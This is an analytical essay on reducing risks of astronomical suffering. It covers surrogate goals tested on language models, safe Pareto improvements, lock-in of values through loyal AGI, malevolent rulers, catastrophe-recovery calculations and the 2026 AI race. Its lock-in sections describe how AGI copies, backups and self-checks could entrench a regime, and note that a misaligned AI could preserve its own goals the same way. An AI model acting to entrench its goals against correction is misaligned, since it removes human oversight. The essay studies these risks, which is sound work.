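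Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Training a model on suitable examples produced the closest match between its responses to surrogate and ordinary threats. A three-step procedure did almost as well. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because information that the threat was harmless might make the model less likely to give in.

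The researchers also checked for side effects, since an agent with this goal might waste resources campaigning against an art installation that burned banknotes. Across 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while training changed them by about 9%.

These results show that language models can respond to surrogate threats in roughly the right way when the situation is simple. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are several generations old, and their only options were to give in or refuse. The researchers had to write their prompts carefully because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones. The researchers did not test whether anyone making threats would threaten the surrogate instead.

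### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a strategic situation that leaves every party at least as well off as before, whatever the original outcome would have been. Ordinary agreements often require people to predict how the original situation would turn out. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing whether Alice and Bob should play Chicken or receive $5 each, where the better choice depends on how they would have played.

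In the game of Chicken, each player can dare or swerve. Each does best by daring while the other swerves, and both do terribly if both dare. If each expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a compromise. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds a third option for the second player, to concede, which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. Without payment, the second player would never concede, because swerving always gives them more points. But conceding produces a large combined score, so both players can benefit if the first pays the second to concede.

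The players agree to settle the matter with a "token game". Each privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. The agreement then determines what they actually do.

| What the players write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
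| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both actually dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve. Each original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This doesn't change the players' incentives, so they should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. Nobody is worse off, and the worst outcome is much less bad.

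The argument assumes that players treat two games with the same structure in the same way, and it requires agreements that both sides will keep. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check by watching what the players do. Courts or concern for reputation might enforce these commitments. A surrogate goal is harder to verify because others must know how the agent makes decisions, though this might sometimes be possible with AI systems. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who act through computer programs, which could "renegotiate" by replacing a bad joint outcome with one that is better for both players.

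The evidence consists of mathematical proofs and computer experiments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between players made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods did. But random games may not resemble real conflicts between AI systems.

Total utilitarians should welcome both proposals, since conflict wastes resources and can destroy happiness as well as cause suffering. But a safe Pareto improvement guarantees a benefit only to the players. If two AI systems indifferent to suffering avoided a war, they might use the resources they saved to create more workers who suffer. The case for this research is therefore strongest where conflict or the carrying out of threats would be a major source of suffering.

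### Gloor's verdict

Gloor judges alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if it is done with little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if it is done with strong concern for avoiding them. Alignment could prevent much of the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause through its workers and simulations, but the risk of near misses, where alignment almost succeeds, offsets some or all of that benefit unless researchers take precautions.

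In 2018, he expected many researchers to take such precautions anyway, because it is sensible to build in several layers of protection when a problem is complex and unfamiliar. He expected this only if researchers were not under strong pressure from a belief that advanced AI was close. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that condition is harder to rely on. A company in a hurry might skip precautions against improbable disasters, since they don't improve its product's ordinary performance. People with suffering-focused views therefore have more reason to work on these precautions themselves.

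## Judging the risk that bad values or institutions become permanent

A corrigible AI lets people correct mistakes, but only if those in charge want to. An AI that reliably obeyed its owners could also help them stay in power and stop anyone else from changing course. Their values and institutions might then last as long as civilisation does.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, uses a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature may still change. For example, if either the United States or China could come to dominate the world after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which of them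 did so might settle much about the far future, even if the winner later rewrote its constitution many times.

### How AI could make arrangements last

Rulers have always died, their successors have had different values, and new officials have reinterpreted old laws. AGI could remove all three sources of change. Following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought describes how a government that dominated the world might keep a constitution forever. The government would train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal. It would give the AGI authority over all military and police robots, and have it stop anyone from building robots that would disobey. It would store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all. The working copies might drift as they learn, so the government would occasionally restart the original and have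 it check them. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two rival countries could make a treaty permanent in the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

Loyal machines would also free rulers from their dependence on other people. Even a brutal dictator needs soldiers to shoot, officials to pass on orders and workers to keep the economy going, and a regime can fall if enough of them refuse. Forethought imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AI to imitate it closely, and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He would not have faced mutiny or old age. Such a ruler might not need to frighten the population. Most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers could choose what those minds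 wanted, so a dictator could rule over subjects who sincerely approved.

People with good intentions could also cause lock-in. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die, and Forethought raises the possibility that moral progress works similarly. If it does, a society that designed its descendants to share its norms would also preserve the moral mistakes it hadn't noticed.

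The way space is divided could also make bad values or institutions permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives several reasons why a settled star system might be easy to defend, even against a much stronger attacker. The distances are enormous, targets light years away are hard to hit, and defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first owners could then keep their systems indefinitely. Who held power permanently would therefore depend on whether governments allocated space by auction, by some principle of fairness or to whoever arrived first. Someone worried about suffering has a further reason for concern, because outsiders could not stop an owner who tortured the inhabitants.

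### Whether anything can last that long

The obvious objection is that nothing has ever lasted that long. Empires fall, religions split, and the effects of even the largest events seem to fade. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as one of the weakest points in his argument that this century could be the most important in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

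Forethought replies that constant change in the past does not show that change will continue. A roulette ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. Much of the change in human societies has come from death, new inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals, and advanced technology could weaken each of these. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything would face no more upheavals from new technology.

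Rulers seeking a billion years of power could secure it in stages. In what Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government that is safe for ten years uses that time to make itself safe for the next twenty, and then for the next forty. Suppose, hypothetically, that it has a 90% chance of surviving each period and that each period is twice as long as the last. Its chance of surviving twenty periods, or about 10.5 million years, is 12%. With a constant 1% risk of falling each year, it would have almost no chance of lasting two thousand years.

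The dispute is about whether the annual risk would keep falling. Past regimes give little reason to expect this, so the case for it rests on technologies that do not yet exist. It also assumes that developers will be able to give an AGI a complicated goal and verify that the AGI keeps it. If they can't, human rulers will find deliberate lock-in much harder. But a misaligned AI that happened to have stable goals could preserve them with the same backups and checks.

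Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Its 2025 essay also estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's expected value, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover. Both claims are subjective judgements, but lock-in can matter even if they are inaccurate, because a small chance of affecting millions of years is important if people can predict the direction of the effect.

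People who think that only extinction has lasting effects have a consistency problem. Forethought points out that AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation behind, so anyone who thinks we cannot tell better lasting civilisations from worse ones has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. If they also consider preventing extinction neutral or harmful, as many people with suffering-focused views do, they have no way to improve the far future and should work on present suffering instead.

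### Small defects and long durations

Suppose a war causes 10,000 units of suffering a year for ten years, or 100,000 in total, while a constitution that gives artificial minds no legal protection causes one unit a year for a million years, or a million in total. With these invented figures, the constitution causes ten times as much suffering as the war. Even if it had only a 10% chance of lasting that long and otherwise did negligible harm, its expected harm would equal the war's.

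Forethought thinks some decisions could become permanent soon after AGI, including how the law treats digital beings. A permanent constitution that treated artificial minds as property could do great harm even if it didn't require cruelty, because later generations who objected to the minds' suffering would be unable to change the law. But on a suffering-focused view, a permanent constitution that protected every mind that could suffer would be one of the best things that could happen.

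A permanent arrangement is harmful only if it leads to a worse outcome than we would get without it. Suppose a mediocre constitution would lead to 30 units of suffering, while an open future has an equal chance of leading to 10 units or 40. The open future is better, with an expected total of 25. But if competition between settlers favoured those who cared least about suffering, as Buhler fears, the chance of the worse result might be 80%. The expected total would then be 34, and the mediocre constitution would be better. Someone who expects moral progress should therefore want to postpone permanent decisions, while someone who expects values to get worse may want to preserve even imperfect values. These figures are also invented, and nobody has good evidence about whether values would improve or get worse.

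### Malevolent leaders

A permanent regime could do the most harm if its leaders wanted others to suffer. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) focus on people who score very highly on at least some of the Dark Tetrad traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for power or gain), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain).

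Their main evidence comes from Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler "loved the film". Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao enjoyed watching it. Between them, these men were directly involved in the Second World War, the Holocaust, the Great Terror and the Great Leap Forward.

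We cannot tell from three leaders remembered for their atrocities how often cruel personalities cause atrocities. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. Lawless conditions could also explain both the killing and the rise of cruel leaders, since people unwilling to betray and murder rarely win power in them. Power itself may make people crueller. Althaus and Baumann even find it plausible that extremist ideologies have affected history much more than individual personalities have.

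Althaus and Baumann argue that personality still matters by comparing leaders with similar beliefs. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This is suggestive, although both men also governed in different circumstances from Stalin's. Althaus and Baumann also cite a study in which US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force, and research linking psychopathy to murder. But they call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad risks such as great-power war "fairly weak", and say they are only somewhat confident of the connection.

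*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts more emphasis on belief. It identifies fanaticism, marked by absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group and a willingness to use any means, as a major driver of eight of the ten greatest atrocities since 1800. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus points out that a fanatic may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count most of humanity among them. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts such people with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason of their own to torture anyone and might be open to compromise. An indifferent conqueror could still cause suffering on a cosmic scale through sentient tools and simulations, but sadists and fanatics would keep inflicting it even when painless methods required fewer resources.

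Khrushchev came to power in the Soviet Union because Stalin died. A dictator with aligned AI and mind uploading might never have a successor. Althaus and Baumann conclude that permanent global rule by a malevolent dictator would be an s-risk as well as an existential risk, because nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism.

People are poor at recognising such leaders in time. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Harry Truman believed that Stalin would keep his agreements. Clever people can also lie on personality questionnaires. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop tests that are hard to fake, perhaps based on what former colleagues report. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours rates the problem as "sometimes recommended" in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, because it knows of fewer good opportunities to work on it than on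 its top priorities.

### Safety measures that entrench rulers

Some protections against catastrophe would also protect a government from its own citizens. Forethought expects rapid progress in AI to bring dangerous inventions, such as bioweapons that many people could make, and governments may respond with widespread surveillance. The cameras and software that find a terrorist's laboratory can also find a meeting of dissidents. The worst result would be stable totalitarianism, in which a regime controls most of life and nobody can overthrow it.

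Work against malevolence carries the same danger. Althaus and Baumann consider whether parents who use genetic selection should select against extreme sadism and psychopathy, as a safeguard against tyrants. They warn that a tyrannical government could use these techniques to make its subjects obedient, by removing every tendency to rebel under the label of "antisocial tendencies".

Global stability, meaning the absence of major war, institutional collapse and reckless races, is possible without permanent rulers. Elections and independent courts let people replace leaders and revise laws without violence, so a society can be peaceful and still correct its mistakes. Proposed measures should be judged by how they affect that ability. An international inspection agency with narrow powers may reduce the risk of war without making any government harder to vote out, whereas a world government with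 its own robot army might end elections as well as war. Timing also matters because a war or coup shortly before lock-in could determine who makes the permanent decisions.

Forethought suggests several ways to keep decisions open. International agreements could slow the development of AGI, and treaties on digital rights or space resources could expire unless governments renewed them. Governments could also temporarily ban claims to territory in space and prevent any single country or company from controlling AGI. These measures have a downside if competition is making things worse in the meantime, and they work only if powerful actors agree to wait.

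Dividing power between many groups does not automatically reduce expected suffering. Suppose each ruler has a 1% chance of being a sadist. If one ruler controls all of space, there is a 1% chance that a sadist controls everything. If 100 rulers each control a hundredth of it, there is about a 63% chance that at least one is a sadist, but on average sadists still control 1% of space. The case for division has to rest on other effects. Forethought thinks that people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be malevolent, and that dictatorship prevents groups with different moral views from trading with one another. If so, division would help, but independent powers could also threaten or fight one another, which is another source of s-risks.

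### Permanently ruling out the worst outcomes

People might avoid some of these problems by making only the worst outcomes impossible and leaving everything else open. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, describes Magnus Vinding's related strategy of keeping a safe distance from many possible disasters at once. Ajantaival thinks people who want very different futures could agree on this strategy, because it doesn't require them to know what the best future is or which disaster is most likely. He also reports DiGiovanni's suggestion to avoid "s-risk-prone persistent states", which are lasting conditions that would eventually lead to large-scale suffering.

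Both suggestions are to influence the general direction of society, for instance by promoting cooperation and concern for suffering. A permanent prohibition would need much more, such as a treaty under which AI systems prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating minds in extreme agony. Such a treaty would still fix far less than a permanent constitution for the whole of society, because people could choose their religion and form of government and decide whether to settle space.

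But the treaty's enforcers would need a fixed definition of extreme agony and a fixed way to tell which minds can feel it, and both are morally and scientifically disputed. A definition that left out some kinds of artificial mind would leave them unprotected for as long as the treaty lasted. One remedy is a rule that lets later generations extend protection to new kinds of mind but never withdraw it. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an extension. A future government might claim, for example, that political dissent causes extreme distress and that the treaty therefore forbids it.

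Enforcement is the harder problem because a sadist could run a torture simulation on a private computer. The enforcers would need the ability to inspect computers everywhere and enough force to overcome any owner who resisted. A body with these powers could impose almost anything else. Forethought warns that the world might commit itself only to some minimal moral norms, which then lead step by step to much more extensive lock-in. If star systems are easy to defend, the enforcers would also have to be in place before settlers left, because nobody could impose the rule on the settlers afterwards.

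The prohibition could therefore make one route to astronomical suffering less likely and open another. To use invented numbers, if it lowered the chance of private cruelty on that scale from 2% to 1%, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a malevolent group capturing the enforcers and causing equal suffering was below 1%. Designers could try to lower the risk of capture by dividing control of the enforcers among several parties and limiting what the enforcers may report or punish, but no one has shown that such limits would hold for millions of years.

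People cannot rule out the worst outcomes forever without locking in some values and an institution to enforce them, but they can lock in much less than a full moral code. They can also do a good deal with measures that can be revised later. Laws against cruelty to artificial minds, or a norm against building AI systems that make threats, could lower the risk during the period when lock-in is most likely.

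### The total utilitarian worry about a mediocre future

Total utilitarians also fear permanent cruelty, but many are more concerned that humanity will settle for a future far less good than it could have been. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this concern should change their priorities. It criticises Nick Bostrom's Maxipok principle, which recommends maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

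Forethought gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. Maxipok recommends forming the government, because it lowers existential risk. To show why this is a mistake, Forethought divides the effect of an action into two parts:

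Total effect = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 means without the action, and 1 means with it. If K₀ is set at 100 units for illustration, the first part is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1 unit from better odds of survival. The second part is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5 units from a worse future. The government therefore lowers the expected value by 4 units.

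The same formula gives different results for someone who counts only suffering. Suppose humanity's survival would lead to 100 units of suffering, so K₀ is −100, and extinction would lead to almost none. Better odds of survival then count as a loss of 1 unit. If the government's authoritarian rule added 5 units of suffering, the total effect would be −6. If its laws instead prevented 5 units, perhaps by protecting artificial minds, the total would be +4, even if society became dull and uniform. The government would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 1 unit of suffering.

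Maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, and no action could produce anything in between. Forethought calls this claim Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it. Forethought answers that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments. A second argument is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary uses, so any future without it is nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about this, but points out that different groups could divide up space. If a fifth of space went to groups that pursued the best use, the future would have roughly a fifth of its potential value, which is neither extremely good nor close to worthless.

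A third argument for Dichotomy holds that value has an upper limit, which a happy civilisation in a single solar system might almost reach. Forethought objects that suffering does not seem to have a matching limit, because a solar system full of torment would become far worse if it were ten times larger. About 10²² star systems may be within humanity's reach. If one happy system is close to the best possible outcome and misery keeps adding up, a chance greater than about one in 10²² that every system will fill with torment is enough to make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Forethought presents this as a problem for the argument, not as a reason to welcome extinction. The objection shows that someone could become strongly downside-focused without giving suffering any special priority at the outset, if they believe that goodness has a limit and badness does not. The conclusion that survival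 is bad also depends on letting an extremely small probability decide the matter, which many people would refuse to do.

The two kinds of view differ most clearly on how space should be divided. If one group filled a tenth of the reachable star systems with happy people and the owners of the rest left them empty forever, a total utilitarian would think nine-tenths of what humanity could have achieved had been wasted. Someone who counts only suffering would see no loss, and would object far more if even one of the empty systems went to a sadist. Both could support Forethought's temporary ban on claiming territory in space, since it gives people time to choose better rules. But the total utilitarian would eventually want the ban to expire, while the other might vote to extend it every time it came up for renewal.

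## Judging the cost of war, catastrophe and social disruption

A war or collapse shortly before lock-in could bring cruel or reckless people to power, so disruption may affect how much suffering the far future contains even if humanity later rebuilds everything it lost.

In a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that disruption would increase this suffering because disasters could lead to war, war to a race to build AGI, and a race to less caution and compromise. The argument works only if every step is true, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

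### From disaster to war, and from war to a race

Tomasik gives little direct evidence that disasters cause wars. He cites the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risks Survey, whose respondents thought most kinds of disaster were far more likely to kill millions of people than to kill everyone, and he thinks damage on this scale would make conflict more likely. His best example is the First World War, without which he thinks the Second would not have happened. Two large shocks since the survey, the global financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, did not lead to war between major powers. But both did far less damage than a disaster that killed a billion people would, so they are weak evidence of what would follow one.

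Tomasik uses the history of nuclear weapons to argue that war encourages arms races. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 dollars. Nazi Germany started a bomb project but never completed it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built their weapons during the Cold War. Tomasik traces India's programme to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to the harsh treaty that followed its 1971 war with India, and Israel's to its conflicts with its neighbours. He thinks war speeds up technology because governments invest heavily and take risks to be first, while hostility makes it hard for them to cooperate.

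This list includes only countries that tried to build the bomb, so it doesn't show how often countries fight wars without starting such a programme. War could also slow AI development. For example, fighting in Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips, most of which are made there.

The present AI race also began without a war between the main competitors. In 2013, Tomasik expected governments to build AGI or at least control it, and he thought a reckless race would most naturally come from international competition, for instance between the United States and China. He was right about the two countries, but private companies now lead the field, and they were competing intensely while the two governments were at peace. If a race is already under way, a war can worsen it but not start it, so war adds less harm by this route.

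### The AI race in late 2026

Competition seems to make caution harder. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown.

In September, the heads of several leading companies agreed that AI development should slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed domestic and global competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Later that month, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require independent audits and a 60-to-90-day pause before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The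 same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected that large companies could afford Amodei's rules but startups could not.

Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen safeguards, while continuing smaller research projects. A race therefore leaves some room for caution. But the delay is only about six weeks, and the commentator thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of competing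 to set a good example also leads its rivals to race.

The American and Chinese governments have begun to discuss the risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed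 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Both countries are still trying to win the AI race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying "We must stay ahead" and Trump as saying that whoever wins in AI wins, although Trump also said that he and Xi wanted moderate safety regulations. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the summit, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that Trump told other leaders at the summit that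 the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

These agreements are modest, but a war between the two countries would probably end them, along with any prospect of a joint slowdown. A war could add less harm because a race is already under way, but more because there is now some cooperation to lose. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### How much worse a race would make the future

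Tomasik guesses that a race to build AGI would make the future 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse in expectation than slow and cautious development. He reasons that groups trying to take over the world would use the first AGI they could get working, while a cooperative project could take account of many values, including concern for suffering subroutines.

His later figures for misaligned and human-guided AI make this claim harder to defend. A rushed AGI is more likely to escape human control, but he estimates about the same amount of suffering in both kinds of future. If his figures are roughly right, loss of control would not by itself make a race much worse for someone who counts only suffering. Any large increase in suffering would have to come from other effects of a race, such as conflict between rival AI systems, near misses that a careful developer would have prevented, or victory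 by a malevolent group. All of these are plausible, but there is no evidence of how much suffering they would add. A total utilitarian can accept the claim more easily, because losing control to an AI that is indifferent to happiness would mean losing most of the future's value.

Tomasik also considers whether anyone can change the outcome. If smarter people always compromise, or always race, a disaster today makes little difference to the outcome. He puts the chance that our actions will determine whether compromise succeeds at "definitely above 33%", and thinks the true figure is higher. He again takes his examples from the nuclear age. Stanislav Petrov helped avert an accidental nuclear war, and the economist Thomas Schelling suggested safeguards that Tomasik thinks nobody else would have proposed. Tomasik also cites a history of the disarmament movement that credits activists with helping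 to turn Ronald Reagan from a hawk into a dove. These cases suggest that individuals can affect how governments handle a dangerous technology, but they don't justify a precise percentage.

### The test for preventing a catastrophe

Preventing a catastrophe may increase expected suffering even if a civilisation that recovered from it would cause more suffering, because some catastrophes would stop humanity from ever settling space. Let S be the expected suffering if the catastrophe does not happen. If it does happen, let r be the chance that civilisation recovers, and let k × S be the expected suffering if it recovers. If civilisation never recovers, the remaining suffering is negligible compared with S. Expected suffering after the catastrophe is then approximately r × k × S, so preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering only if r × k is greater than 1.

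Gloor estimates that large biological or nuclear catastrophes have about an 80% to 93% chance of merely delaying space settlement. k must be greater than 1.25 if r is 80%, and greater than about 1.08 if r is 93%.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cautious future would contain 100 units of suffering and a race would lead to 200. Suppose also that the chance of a race is 50% without a catastrophe and 80% after a catastrophe and recovery. Expected suffering is then 150 units without the catastrophe and 180 if civilisation recovers from it, so k is 1.2. If r is 80%, expected suffering after the catastrophe is 144 units, so preventing the catastrophe adds 6. If r is 93%, expected suffering after the catastrophe is about 167 units, so preventing the catastrophe removes about 17. Prevention reduces expected suffering only if r is above about 83%, which is within Gloor's range.

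The table applies the same method to each of Tomasik's guesses about how much worse a race would be. The last column uses another invented case, in which a race is already 90% likely and a catastrophe raises this to 95%.

| How much worse a race makes the future | k, if the chance of a race rises from 50% to 80% | Prevention reduces suffering if r is above | Same threshold, if the chance rises from 90% to 95% |
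|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 97% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 1.12 | 89% | 98% |
| 100% | 1.20 | 83% | 97% |
| 1,000% | 1.50 | 67% | 95% |

Every threshold in the last column is above 93%. So if a race is likely anyway, the risk of a race is not enough to justify preventing a catastrophe with an r in Gloor's range. This comparison is limited, because a collapse that severe would probably end the present race instead of speeding it up, and the survivors' descendants might not be able to build AGI for centuries. The important question would then be whether those descendants were more likely to race than we are.

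The verdict also depends on how likely it is that anyone can change the outcome. Suppose there is only a one-in-three chance that a catastrophe would affect the probability of a race. In the first invented case, that probability then rises on average from 50% to 60%, k falls to about 1.07, and r must be above about 94%. Tomasik suggests multiplying an action's expected harms and benefits by the chance that the outcome can be influenced. When a catastrophe might prevent space settlement, this discount applies to the benefit of avoiding a race but not to the harm of making settlement more likely, so it can reverse the verdict.

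A total utilitarian who expects the future to be good does not need this test, because they would count it as a loss whether a catastrophe ended civilisation or left a worse one behind. For someone who counts only suffering, the first outcome could prevent future suffering, while the second would add to it.

Less extreme suffering-focused views may pass the test easily. At an exchange rate of 100, the simple flawed paradise, with 1% of people miserable, is worth −1 for every 100 people. If 1.5% were miserable after a recovery, another invented figure, the value would be −51.5, which is 51.5 times as bad. Preventing the catastrophe would then be worthwhile even if the chance of recovery were only 2%.

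### Whether civilisation would recover

The table shows the median estimates that Tomasik quotes from the 2008 survey. They give a rough idea of how r differs between disasters. The last column is an upper limit on r because it assumes that civilisation recovers from every disaster that leaves survivors.

| Disaster | More than 1 million deaths | More than 1 billion deaths | Extinction | Highest r after a billion deaths |
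|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 80% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 87% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 90% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 99% |

k would have to be greater than 1.25 for an engineered pandemic that kills more than a billion people, but only greater than about 1.01 for a natural one. Dividing one median answer by another is crude, and the answers are opinions from 2008, before modern AI or recent advances in biotechnology. Even so, the differences between the rows help explain why Tomasik changed his mind in 2015. Once he took the risk of extinction from malicious biotechnology seriously, r was too low for his argument to apply to that risk.

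Survivors would also have to rebuild. Tomasik thinks civilisation is fairly robust, since it arose independently in several parts of the world, and the Maya matched many achievements of African and Asian civilisations without contact with them. The evidence about industry is weaker because no two industrial revolutions have been completely independent. Survivors would have written records and perhaps trained people, such as submarine crews, but earlier generations would already have used the most accessible minerals and fossil fuels. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in Tomasik's essay, estimated that once survivors could communicate and were growing as fast as early farmers did, humanity would return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. The researcher Carl Shulman guessed that the risk of never recovering would be fairly low even after a nuclear war that killed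 the overwhelming majority of people.

A delay of 20,000 years would hardly reduce the eventual amount of suffering. It is 0.002% of a billion years, so by Bostrom's reasoning about delay, a recovered civilisation could still settle almost as much of space. Gloor accepts this and adds that a delay would matter only if it lasted millions of years.

### Whether the rebuilt world would be worse

Tomasik compares a collapse of civilisation to rolling the dice again. He thinks the present world is unusually humane by historical standards, citing Steven Pinker's account of long declines in violence, slavery and torture, so he expects a random alternative to be worse. He argues that conflict would force survivors to redevelop technology, but that no similar pressure would make them redevelop democracy. He adds that people in fear and poverty have less energy to care about others, least of all about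 computer programs that might suffer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz reach a similar conclusion using an argument by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Recent social progress is unusual in human history and nobody understands very well what caused it, so we can't be confident that it would start again after an interruption. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some loss, but it is little help in estimating whether k would be 1.05 or 5. Progress here also mainly means improvement in how people treat one another. Factory farming grew during the same period, so someone who gives moral weight to animals has less reason to think that the present course is better than average.

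Other arguments suggest that a rebuilt civilisation might be no worse. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that countries with inclusive institutions sustain innovation better, which would give humane societies an advantage in the long run. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that survivors would have to learn to cooperate before they could settle space. Tomasik replies that they might cooperate through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty limited to their own group.

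Slower development could help too. Gloor suggests that without cheap fossil fuels, AI might arrive later, when power was more evenly spread between countries, but he does not know whether this would make arms races more or less likely. He thinks it more likely than not that a recovered civilisation would be worse, but he has little confidence in this. That judgement is not enough to pass the test, because if r is 80%, someone who thinks a recovered future would be only 10% worse should still expect prevention to increase suffering.

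### Limited wars and financial crises

Some disruptions, such as a financial crisis or a non-nuclear war between two countries, are almost certain not to end civilisation. If r is 99.9%, k only has to be greater than about 1.001, and if r is exactly 1, any worsening is enough. But a disaster certain to cause extinction has an r of zero, so r × k is zero however bad a recovery would have been. This is why, if only suffering counts, the case for global stability is stronger than the case for preventing extinction.

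Suppose a limited war raised the chance of a race from 90% to 91% and, as before, a race would lead to twice as much suffering as a cautious future. Expected suffering would rise from 190 to 191 units, so k would be about 1.005. With an r of 99.9%, preventing the war would reduce expected suffering by about 0.4%, which is small but applies to all the suffering in the far future.

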